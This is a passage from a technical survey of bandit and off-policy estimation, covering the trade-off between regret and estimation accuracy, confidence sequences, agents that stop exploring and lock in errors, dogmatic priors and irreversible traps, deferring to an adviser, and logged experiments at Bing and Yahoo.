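where I(t) is 1 if the agent took B and 0 otherwise. The propensities cancel in the numerator, and what remains is B's total reward divided by its expected number of trials. The variance is at most E[R²]/Σ p(t), so it shrinks like 1/log n and the estimate converges. After a million rounds the standard error is 0.18. The plain average still does better, at 0.13, because it divides by the actual number of trials.

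Both the plain average and the propensity-weighted average (IPS) rely on B's value staying the same. More than half of the expected trials, 7.5 out of 14.4, fall in the first thousand rounds. If B's value changed after that, the plain average would mostly reflect the old value. IPS counts every period equally, which is why it multiplies the few late trials by such large numbers.

### Weights that adapt to the log

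Unlike the agent with the 1/t schedule, an agent whose propensities depend on rewards can't calculate the sum of its propensities in advance, because it doesn't know how often it will want to take B later. Hadad and colleagues therefore average the rounds' doubly robust contributions using weights h(t), each computed only from what happened before round t.

They prove that the error divided by its estimated standard error is approximately normal when the log is long, provided the weights meet three conditions. First, the effective sample size must grow without limit. Second, the sum of h(t)²/p(t), which largely determines the variance, must end up close to its expected value, so that early luck doesn't decide how precise the estimate is. Third, no small group of rounds may dominate. The theorem also assumes that potential outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that either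 the propensity converges or the reward model converges to the right value.

The simplest choice is to make the weight h(t) proportional to the square root of the propensity p(t), so that h(t)²/p(t) is the same in every round. If the agent becomes less likely to choose B, the weight drops just enough to keep each round's contribution to the variance constant.

These weights work if the propensity never falls below C/t^α, for some positive C and some α less than 1. The 1/t schedule just misses this condition. Under it, the variance with square-root weights tends to E[R²]/4, which is half that of IPS but still does not shrink to zero. Weights equal to the propensities do meet the three general conditions for this schedule, because the schedule is fixed in advance.

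Hadad and colleagues prefer a second scheme, which estimates the future propensities by averaging a scenario in which the agent keeps favouring the action with one in which the propensity falls as fast as the C/t^α floor allows. The resulting weights are closer to the propensities themselves, so they discount the rare late trials more heavily.

They tested the methods on three actions, using Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best. A floor of 1/(3t^0.7) kept every propensity above zero. When the actions differed greatly, the worst one was tried only about 50 times in 100,000 rounds, but intervals from the adaptive weights had roughly the right coverage. The plain average often had the smaller error in such cases, but its usual intervals missed the true value far too often when the actions were similar or equal. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*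 (2021) extends approximately normal estimates to agents that take the situation into account, again assuming that exploration fades without reaching zero.

### Regret against accuracy

An agent can't have both low regret and an accurate estimate of how much worse B is. If it tries B m times, its regret is Δm, and for rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 its standard error is 0.5/√m. Therefore

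standard error × √regret = (0.5/√m) × √(Δm) = 0.5√Δ.

The number of trials cancels out. The table shows this for a million rounds, with A worth 0.9 and B worth 0.5. It leaves out the tiny error in A's estimate.

| Probability of B in round t | Expected trials of B | Regret | Standard error of plain average | Standard error × √regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
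| 1/√t | 2,000 | 800 | 0.011 | 0.32 |
| 1/t | 14.4 | 5.8 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

This calculation leaves open whether a clever adaptive rule or a better estimator could get round the limit. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that none can by more than a constant factor. Let there be two actions with bounded rewards, drawn independently from the same distributions in every round. Then for every policy π and every estimator D of the gap after n rounds,

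max over ν of [ E|D − Δ(ν)| × √R(ν, π) ] ≥ c,

where ν is a pair of reward distributions, Δ(ν) is the gap between their means, R(ν, π) is the regret after n rounds, and c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. The gaps must not shrink as n grows.

Simchi-Levi and Wang prove this by comparing two worlds, as in the proof of the bound for a single rare action. They add that in one of the worlds the expected number of trials of the inferior action equals the regret divided by the gap, so low regret makes the worlds hard to tell apart. For rewards of −1 or 1, their argument gives a constant of only about 0.08√Δ, so the theorem establishes the form of the trade-off much better than its size.

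They call a combination of policy and estimator Pareto optimal if no other combination improves the regret or the error without worsening the other. A combination is Pareto optimal exactly when the largest product of error and √regret stays bounded as n grows. These comparisons ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so an error that shrinks like 1/√log n, as in the 1/t example, counts as constant.

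Their algorithm has two phases. At first it favours actions with a high IPS estimate of total reward, while still giving both a fair chance. Once one action falls behind by more than chance could plausibly explain, the algorithm drops it as a candidate but still forces a trial with a probability of order 1/t^α, where the user picks α between 0 and 1. The regret is then at most of order

log(n)/Δ + Δ n^(1−α) log(n),

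and with high probability the error is at most of order 1/√(n^(1−α)). At α = 0 the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate, so its error shrinks as fast as in an ordinary randomised trial and its regret grows in proportion to n. At α = 1 the regret is logarithmic, but the bound on the error no longer shrinks, because the algorithm estimates the gap by plain IPS.

In simulations with 1,000 runs and two very different actions, the average estimate was accurate to within 1% even at α = 1. But individual estimates became more scattered as α grew, and this scatter is what matters to an agent with a single log. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, published in 2025, extends the design to experiments with a few large batches and to rewards whose baseline shifts arbitrarily from round to round.

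In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) find the same trade-off in a different problem. An observer sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, and wants to estimate what each action is worth. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means between 0.25 and 0.75, the observer's worst-case error is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of trials. This limit would hold even if the observer saw the rewards. Even without the rewards, an observer who knows the learner's algorithm and the best action's value can match the limit up to a constant for some standard algorithms, because when a learner gives up on an action depends on how bad the action is.

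The trade-off disappears when trying B doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If A and B are worth the same, the agent can split its rounds evenly with no regret. If B is better in some situations, an agent that only maximizes reward will keep taking it there. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports that Duan and colleagues showed in 2024 that sufficiently varied situations may allow the best regret and the best accuracy at once. This is little help when B is worse in every situation.

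### Many actions at once

Zhang and Wang study agents that choose a treatment for each member of a network, where one member's treatment can change another's outcome. They prove that in the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds until there are more rounds than possible assignments of treatments. With 30 people and two treatments, there are over a billion possible assignments, so the agent will never reach that point in practice.

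They solve this by grouping assignments by the exposure they produce, for example by whether fewer than half of a person's neighbours receive the treatment. Giving everyone in a cluster the same treatment reduces the number of options further. The trade-off between regret and accuracy then applies to the groups, and their algorithm achieves it. But a group's value is an average over assignments drawn from it by a rule that the agent fixes beforehand. An agent that later picks one assignment from the group may get a different result, just as an estimate for one mix of versions of a treatment may not hold for another.

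Sometimes the agent chooses several items together, such as three headlines out of twenty. That example has 1,140 possible sets, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the set. *On Pareto Optimality for the Multinomial Logistic Bandit* (2025) points out that treating every set as a separate action leads to large estimation errors. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, avoid this by assuming that a set's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, so trying one set also provides evidence about sets that overlap with it.

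When only the total reward is visible, Xie and colleagues' algorithm picks a set uniformly at random with probability 1/(2t^α) in round t, where α is at most 1/2. Apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on which sets are allowed, the error for sets of m items out of d is at most of order √(m³d/n^(1−α)). This bound depends on the number of items rather than the far larger number of sets. If the agent can see each item's reward separately, its estimates improve while the regret stays of the same order. These results rely heavily on the assumption that a set's reward is the sum of its items' rewards, but Xie and colleagues motivate their work with a video platform where the effects of joint changes were far from additive.

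### How much to explore

The theorems describe what an agent can trade, but it still has to choose how much of each it wants. One way is to minimise the sum of its regret per round and its standard error. With a gap of 0.4 and a reward standard deviation of 0.5, this sum is

0.4m/n + 0.5/√m,

and for a million rounds it is smallest at about 7,300 trials of B, or 0.7% of the rounds. The best m grows like n^(2/3) and the sum shrinks like n^(−1/3), so eight times as many rounds halve it. An agent that cares more about accuracy would multiply the second term by a constant and explore more.

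In practice, the agent doesn't know the gap or the noise when it starts. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, propose three rules that estimate both as they run and still achieve the n^(−1/3) rate for a combined measure of regret and error. One keeps recalculating the best allocation numerically and generally does best. The other two use a fixed formula to mix extra exploration into an existing bandit algorithm, which takes less computation and is easier to explain to a manager. Of these two, the one that explores in proportion to each action's noise does better when the leading actions are close in value and their noise differs.

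Lin and colleagues also show that adaptive sampling can improve estimates when regret doesn't matter. If the variances were known, the best way to estimate all the means would be to try each action in proportion to the standard deviation of its reward. An agent can learn the standard deviations from a modest pilot phase and then estimate the means more accurately than if it tried every action equally often. Adaptive sampling can therefore help estimation when it favors actions with noisier rewards, even though it harms estimation when it favors actions with higher rewards.

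### Estimates that stay valid whenever the agent stops

An agent that checks its estimate after every round and stops as soon as B looks clearly worse will often stop on a fluke, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one time chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 95%, all contain the true value, so they remain valid whenever the agent stops.

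Hadad and colleagues used such sequences for the plain average. The sequences hold under any rule for choosing actions, even one that never randomises. However, the agent has to know a bound on the rewards or their variance, and the intervals are often wide.

Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, change the way the agent explores instead. In round t, with probability δ(t), the agent chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin. Otherwise, it follows a bandit algorithm, which can be of any kind. If δ(t) shrinks more slowly than t^(−1/4), they can construct a confidence sequence that is approximately valid in the long run and converges to the average difference between the actions. If that difference settles at a nonzero value, the agent is certain to detect it eventually. The method doesn't assume that every round's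 outcomes come from the same distribution, so it can handle drift in B's value.

This takes far more exploration than the earlier guarantees. With δ(t) = t^(−0.24), the coin alone produces about 24,000 trials of B in a million rounds, twelve times as many as exploring B with probability 1/√t. The condition restricts only how fast exploration fades, so the agent can explore less by scaling δ(t) down by a constant, if it accepts wider intervals. In *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of guarantee with grouping assignments in networks, and establish the trade-off between regret and accuracy even when rewards change arbitrarily from round to round.

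## Theorems on lasting error and on trials that cannot be undone

An algorithm with logarithmic regret keeps trying every action forever, even if rarely. But an agent that values early rewards more than late ones may do best to stop trying B. Its estimate of B then stops changing, and if that estimate is wrong, nothing the agent sees later will correct it.

### A seller who gives up on the better price

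Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who doesn't know what customers will pay to a gambler at a two-armed slot machine, where each arm is a price. Even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse price, because at some point further trials no longer seem worth their cost.

Suppose that every customer buys at the low price, which earns 0.50 per customer. The high price earns 1 per sale. In a strong market 60% of customers buy at the high price, so it earns an average of 0.60 per customer, and in a weak market 40% do, so it earns 0.40. The seller thinks the two markets are equally likely and has a discount factor of 0.9, so each round's profit counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous round's.

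Every sale at the high price multiplies the odds of a strong market by 1.5, and every refusal divides them by 1.5. The best policy is to charge the high price until refusals outnumber sales by two, then charge the low price forever. At that point, the probability of a strong market is 4/13, or about 31%. Another trial at the high price would earn 0.46 on average, compared with 0.50 at the low price, and the chance of learning something useful doesn't make up the difference. The low price sells equally well in both markets, so it provides no further evidence. The probability therefore stays at 31%, and the seller makes the same choice in every later round.

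In a strong market, the seller abandons the better price if refusals ever outnumber sales by two, which happens with probability (2/3)², or 44%. A more patient seller, with a discount factor of 0.99, holds out until refusals lead by six, which lowers the probability of this mistake to 9%. With a discount factor of 0.999 the probability is about 1%, and it is above zero for every discount factor below 1.

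None of this involves bad reasoning. Of the sellers who give up under the first policy, 31% are in a strong market, which matches the probability they assign to being in one. But they have no reason to pay to find out whether their own market is strong.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example where B's value changes over time. A always gives a reward of 0.5. B gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that this round never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth trying at the start because there is a one in four chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries B in round 100 and gets 0, its probability that B will ever give 1 drops to 1 in 103, and it expects to lose more than it gains by trying B again. If B starts giving 1 in round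 101, the agent will keep choosing A and get half the available reward for the rest of time.

Experiments are even less useful to a seller whose customers know that buying today may raise the price tomorrow. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, such a seller often does best by setting prices from which it learns nothing, and may start with a price below the lowest amount the buyer could be willing to pay.

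### Games in which nobody sees the mistake

Players in a game can also keep false beliefs, because they see how others respond to the moves they make but not how others would have responded to different ones. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition. Each player does what is best given his beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

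Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, illustrate this with a central bank that chooses between high and low inflation. Its payoff is 2 for low unemployment plus 1 for low inflation. The bank believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, for a total of 1, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2. In fact unemployment would be low either way, so low inflation would give it 3. The bank never learns this because it never tries low inflation. Fudenberg and Levine use the example to explain American monetary policy in the 1960s, though they think it describes the short run better than the long run. Sargent, Williams and Zha give a more detailed account, in which even a period of high inflation produces some relevant data.

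The same outcome is possible in a Nash equilibrium. If consumers really would respond to low inflation with high unemployment, the bank would be right to avoid low inflation, and the consumers would lose nothing by their strategy because they never have to carry it out. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) note in *Learning and Equilibrium* that in two-player games every self-confirming outcome is also a Nash equilibrium outcome, as long as everyone who plays the same role has the same beliefs. This is no longer true with three players, because two of them can disagree about what the third would do.

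*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) uses a version of the standard example, which comes from Fudenberg and Kreps. Player 1 either passes or calls in player 3. If player 1 passes, player 2 has the same choice. If both pass, the game ends. If either calls in player 3, she chooses left or right without knowing who called her.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
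|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1 | 1 |
| Someone calls, player 3 goes left | 3 | 0 |
| Someone calls, player 3 goes right | 0 | 3 |

Suppose player 1 believes that player 3 would go right, and player 2 believes that she would go left. Each expects to get 0 from giving her the move, so both pass and get 1. Player 3 never moves, so neither ever sees evidence against his belief.

No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let λ be the probability that player 3 would go left. Player 1 would get 3λ on average by calling her in, so passing is best for him only if λ is at most 1/3. Player 2 would get 3(1 − λ) on average, so passing is best for him only if λ is at least 2/3. These conditions can't both hold, so whatever player 3 would do, at least one of the others is giving up reward by passing. If she would toss a fair coin, both are giving up reward, since either could get 1.5 on average by calling her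 in.

If players 1 and 2 know player 3's payoffs, they can sometimes predict her move without an experiment. Dekel and colleagues give her 0 for going left, x for going right if player 1 called her, and y for going right if player 2 did. If x and y are both positive, she always prefers right, and player 2 can work this out and will call her. If both are negative, she always prefers left, and player 1 will call her. But if one is positive and the other negative, her best move depends on who she thinks called her. Players 1 and 2 can then still disagree about what she would do, and both may keep passing.

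Otherwise the players have to experiment. Fudenberg and Kreps (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, point out that differing beliefs about unreached parts of a game can persist indefinitely if players only see the moves that people make. Their work on experimentation, which Fudenberg and Levine summarise in their 2009 survey, shows that outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows can't last if players try every action infinitely often at every decision they reach in normal play.

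Experimenting with probability 1/t in round t is enough, because the number of trials then grows without limit. In the example, players 1 and 2 would keep calling in player 3 now and then and learn what she does. But a player who gets a turn only when someone else experiments will experiment with probability about 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64, so that player experiments only once or twice on average, however many rounds are played, and mistakes deeper in the game can persist. If players instead experiment at a fixed rate, and each can see all earlier moves, they learn the best final moves first, then the best moves before those, and so on back to the start.

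It is less clear that players would choose to experiment this much. Fudenberg and Levine showed in other work that players who simply maximise their expected reward will experiment enough to rule out non-Nash outcomes if their discount factor is close enough to 1, so they need patience, as Rothschild's seller does. Their *Whither Game Theory?* adds that players will experiment less if an experiment could go very badly.

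### A prior that threatens disaster

The seller at least tried the high price, whereas a Bayesian agent with an unfortunate prior may never deviate from an arbitrary course. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability, so it never rules out the truth in advance. It learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

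Their construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always A", and any ordinary prior ξ of the kind AIXI uses. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The new prior mixes the two with weights

1/2 for ν and ε/2 for ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weight. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).

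If the agent deviates, it expects no reward from ν and at most 1 per round from ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that any deviation leads to disaster, so it will keep taking A for a reward of 0.02 per round even if B would earn 1. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. They show that for any computable policy, some dogmatic prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy would earn, in every environment.

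The problem arises even though the mixed prior gives every computable environment a positive probability and so doesn't rule out the true one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture. The extended proof pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviation and gives the copy far more weight.

Researchers disagree about how likely such a prior is in practice. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* argues that a hypothesis with a special law for one action, and no other effects, takes extra bits to describe, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it little weight. The threat must also be impossible to check except by taking the action. However, what counts as simple depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. For plain prediction, changing the language changes the number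 of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI, because a bad choice of language can produce the dogmatic prior. The post's argument therefore needs a reason to think that the agent's language is natural, and nobody has found a generally accepted standard for that.

The other remedy is to make the agent explore. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would give an environment that doesn't come from ν. In some of these environments, deviating is the best choice, and when the agent tries it and no disaster follows, its belief in ν collapses. But if the threat had been real, the same draw would have ruined the agent.

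### Actions that cannot be undone

In all the bandit problems so far, a bad trial loses the agent one round's reward. *Musings on Exploration* gives examples of trials that do far more harm, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward close to the ground. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually try such things.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen et al., 2019) shows that such an agent exists if it only looks a bounded distance ahead. The requirement is weak because the best achievable reward depends on the agent's current position, so an agent that has ruined its prospects still counts as optimal if nothing it could do would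 improve them.

The weak requirement still forces the agent to try everything. Suppose that it tries some plan in a certain kind of situation only ten times, although the situation keeps recurring. A second environment could be identical except that the eleventh attempt brings maximal reward for ever. The agent would see the same things in both environments, so it would never make the eleventh attempt in the second one either, and it would not be asymptotically optimal there. The argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent has to try the plan infinitely often. As in the lower bounds on estimation, the proof relies on two environments that produce the same log.

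The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent with such rewards would have nothing to gain from the imagined alternative. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when this assumption fails.

If some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent whenever a certain situation occurs, and the situation keeps occurring, destruction becomes certain. With a chance of 0.1% per attempt, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with probability 37% and 10,000 attempts with probability below 0.01%. The only other possibility is that such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" in that case, because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. Their definition would also cover an agent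 that had made its surroundings perfectly safe, so incapacitation need not be bad. The theorem doesn't limit how long either outcome can take to occur.

The guarantee requires more exploration than the schedules in the previous section provide. Suppose that B's true value shows only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores in round t with probability 1/t will make only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 informative trial on average, however long it runs. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider agents that explore when they expect to learn a lot by doing so.

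An agent has to give up either the guarantee or its safety. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI may likewise decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. Not exploring, which keeps a seller on the wrong price for ever, also keeps a cautious agent alive.

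### Deferring to an adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time. Its example has two possible environments. In one, A earns 1 in every round, and a single B reduces all later rewards to 0. In the other, A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to try one of the actions first. Whatever rule it uses to choose, in at least one of the environments it has at least an even chance of losing all later reward. No exploration strategy avoids this, so the agent needs information from another source.

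In Kosoy's model it comes from an adviser. In each round, the agent either acts or lets the adviser act, and then sees what the adviser did and what happened. Her theorem assumes that

- there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, where a hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour,
- the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value,
- in every state, the adviser takes some action that is best in the long run with probability above some ε.

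The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and, for a fixed number of rounds, follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the adviser might take that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the adviser choose. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

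An agent with discount factor γ has a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proves that over a horizon of H rounds, the agent's total regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and with high probability it calls on the adviser at most about H^(1/4) times. Ignoring constants, the bounds for a horizon of 100 million rounds are a loss of about 1% of the possible reward and about 100 calls. In a bandit problem without traps, even an adviser who picks actions at random meets the assumptions, and the agent still learns to do nearly as well as possible.

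The constants are large, though. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an adviser who picks a best action at least a tenth of the time, the regret bound exceeds the total possible reward for any horizon below about 28 million rounds, even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1. The agent must also fix its settings in advance for a particular discount factor.

The adviser's choices replace the exploration rounds the agent would otherwise need to learn what B is worth. Overlap then has to hold only for a best action in each state, because the theorem doesn't require accurate values for the others. If the adviser never takes B, the agent may never learn what B would have brought, but an action at least as good is available. Kosoy also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the agent or the adviser takes it. This is the consistency condition applied to who acts, and it would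 fail if, for instance, other people responded differently to the adviser than to the agent.

Cohen and colleagues extend deference to environments where situations may never recur, so the agent can't check actions state by state. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor act with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simulation with a weak mentor and an environment with real dangers, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's because it compares the agent with the mentor instead of the best policy and doesn't limit the losses along the way. The agent's safety while exploring still depends on the mentor's judgement.

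### How uncertainty defines a trap

*Musings on Exploration* proposes deference only for the early stages. It argues that once an agent knows roughly how the world works, it can usually recognise a real trap from other evidence. For example, small nuclear tests show what a full arsenal would do. The agent should then explore only where it expects the knowledge to be worth more than what it loses by exploring.

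In a comment on the post, Kosoy replies that this underestimates the problem. An agent's prior may contain simple hypotheses that predict well until some critical moment and then mislead it, and no earlier evidence will expose them. An agent that delegates can hand over the decision at that moment.

She also argues that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how one divides uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while B leads to each with probability 50%. If a single hypothesis describes these chances, A is the better choice, and an agent that takes it has no regret, even if it ends up in hell.

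We can also describe the same situation as a set of deterministic worlds, each with fixed outcomes for A and B. If the two outcomes are independent, A leads to hell and B to heaven in 15% of these worlds, and taking A in those worlds is an irreversible mistake. An agent that knew which world it was in would reach heaven 85% of the time, so the agent that takes A has an expected regret of 0.15. Yet its action and its chance of reaching heaven are the same under both descriptions.

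Kosoy gives a physical version of the example. If some deeper theory could predict quantum events that look random to us, a strategy that is optimal for someone who knows only quantum mechanics might look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory.

She concludes that designers can't realistically promise an agent that will almost certainly cope with every trap, but they can aim for one that acts optimally given their own beliefs. The choice of beliefs then matters even more, because an agent with a dogmatic prior also acts optimally given its beliefs.

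## Simulations and logs of deployed systems

The theorems about estimators leave out constants and assume that rewards fit the model. Simulations can show the size of the errors, and logs of deployed systems can show whether the assumptions hold well enough in practice.

### Simulations with a known answer

Ma and colleagues tested the Switch estimator, which combines plain averages with inverse propensity scoring (IPS), on a problem that is hard for both methods. There are k actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1 at even odds, and the target policy picks uniformly among them. The behaviour policy gives √k of the actions a probability of 1/k² each and splits the remaining probability evenly among the others. The log has n = 1.5 × k rounds.

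The theory predicts that the squared error stays constant for plain averages and falls as n^(−1/2) for IPS and as 1/n for Switch. The simulated errors, averaged over 100,000 trials, followed these rates closely.

With k = 10,000, the log has 15,000 rounds, and the agent tries each common action about 1.5 times on average but never tries about 22% of them. Plain averages count the untried actions as 0, so the estimate is about 0.39 instead of 0.5. A longer log doesn't help, because the number of actions grows with it. IPS doesn't have this bias, but it gives each of the 100 rare actions a weight of 10,000. Only 1.5% of logs contain a trial of a rare action, and if that trial earns a reward, it adds 0.67 to the estimate. The typical error of IPS is therefore about 0.06. Switch in effect ignores the rare actions, which make up only 1% of the target policy's choices, and its typical error is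 about 0.006.

Switch does so well here because the rare actions have little effect on the target policy's value. If the target policy were "always B", where B is the rare action, ignoring B would mean ignoring the only action being evaluated.

Sachdeva and colleagues studied logs in which some actions have no trials. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and gave the agent a reward of 1 for naming the object correctly. Their behaviour policy, a partly trained network, named 57% of the objects correctly. They set every propensity below 0.01 to zero and made the policy more and more decisive, until 81% of the actions had no support.

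Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) chose worse policies as support shrank, and did much worse when the researchers recorded the rewards as −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. Banning all untried actions also worked poorly, but limiting how often a policy may take them worked well. With the limit tuned on fully labelled data, the chosen policy named 88.4% of objects correctly when 43% of actions lacked support, and 85.2% when 81% did. (The table's caption calls these figures error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the best-informed method has the highest ones.) The doubly robust estimator also did well, except when the researchers hid some of the input features from its reward model.

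These figures understate how harmful missing support can be. The behaviour policy left out labels to which it gave low probability, and most of them were wrong, so leaving them out did little harm. An agent that dropped B after an unlucky start may be avoiding a good action. The experiment also measured how good the chosen policy was, which is an easier test than estimating the value of an untried action.

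*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* reports a newer simulation that varies the share of situations in which the behaviour policy acts deterministically. The bias of both IPS and the doubly robust estimator grew with that share. Adding logs from other domains, such as other markets, didn't help when the estimator treated the domains as interchangeable, because their rewards differ. The paper's estimator allows for these differences and was generally the most accurate.

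### Randomised ad placement at Bing

Companies often have huge logs without deliberate randomisation, and these can mislead. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing, using 4,000 result pages. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the top advertisement had a high predicted click rate, and on 6.2% of the others. This makes a strong top advertisement seem to help the one below it.

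Splitting the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate reversed the relation. The figures were 4.8% and 5.1% on pages where that predicted rate was low, and 15.6% and 18.1% where it was high. The likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every advertisement. An unrecorded factor could reverse the relation again.

Bottou and colleagues randomised part of Bing's advertising system. An advertisement appears above the search results only if its score, roughly the advertiser's bid times the predicted click rate, exceeds a minimum called the reserve. On each page, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The log covered 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate what would have happened with lower reserves, they gave more weight to pages that had drawn low multipliers.

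The further the proposed change is from the usual setting, the less the log reveals. The logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, so if the reserves change by a factor ρ, the effective sample size is about

22 million × exp(−(ln ρ / 0.3)²).

That is about 14 million pages for a cut of 18%, but only about 100,000 for a cut of 50%.

Bottou and colleagues drop the few pages with extreme weights and report separate intervals for two sources of error in the estimate. The outer interval covers the sampling error in the remaining pages. The inner interval covers what the dropped pages could contribute if their outcomes could lie anywhere in the possible range. More data of the same kind can narrow a wide outer interval, but narrowing a wide inner interval requires a different way of exploring. In their plots, the inner interval widened sharply once the proposed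 reserves fell outside the range that the random multipliers had covered.

The estimates were checked against a second set of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The number of advertisements, the number of clicks and the revenue per page closely matched the estimates. Compared with the unmodified system, the randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements above the results and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

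This was an easy test, since the log contained millions of pages with reserves near the proposed level. It is weak evidence about an action with a propensity of 0.0001. Bottou and colleagues also extended the useful range by weighting each page by the probability of its set of advertisements instead of the probability of its exact multiplier. Users see the advertisements but not the reserves, so two reserves that produce the same page must produce the same clicks. This weighting made the inner interval much narrower.

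Bottou and colleagues deliberately left some consequences of lower reserves out of their estimates. Bing assigned a setting to each page view separately, regardless of the user, so users had little chance to get used to a new one. Advertisers might also change their bids if Bing lowered its reserves permanently. The researchers ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and the pages they used for the check don't reflect those reactions either.

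### Replaying news recommendations at Yahoo

Yahoo's front page featured one news story at a time, chosen from about 20. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed some visitors a randomly chosen story, which produced a log of about 40 million events. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used this log to evaluate other ways of choosing stories.

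The method goes through the log one event at a time and checks which story the new policy would show. If it is the story the visitor saw, the method keeps the event. Otherwise it skips the event, and a policy that learns is not updated on it. When the logged stories were chosen uniformly at random from 20, one event in 20 matches on average, so 40 million events leave about 2 million.

During the same ten days, Yahoo showed other visitors the story with the highest estimated click rate and updated the estimates every five minutes. The replayed click rates were very close to the actual ones, both for individual stories and for the whole policy on each day. The error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matching events, as the theory predicts.

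A policy that always shows the most popular story shows it to the same visitor repeatedly, and people probably become less likely to click on a story they have already seen. Visitors who get random stories rarely see such repeats. For this comparison, Li and colleagues therefore counted consecutive views of the same story by one visitor as a single view. This worked because they knew how random exploration differed from following the policy and had recorded who saw what. Without the correction, the 40 million exploration rounds would have given a precise estimate of the click rate when stories rarely repeat, which differs slightly from the policy's click rate in use.

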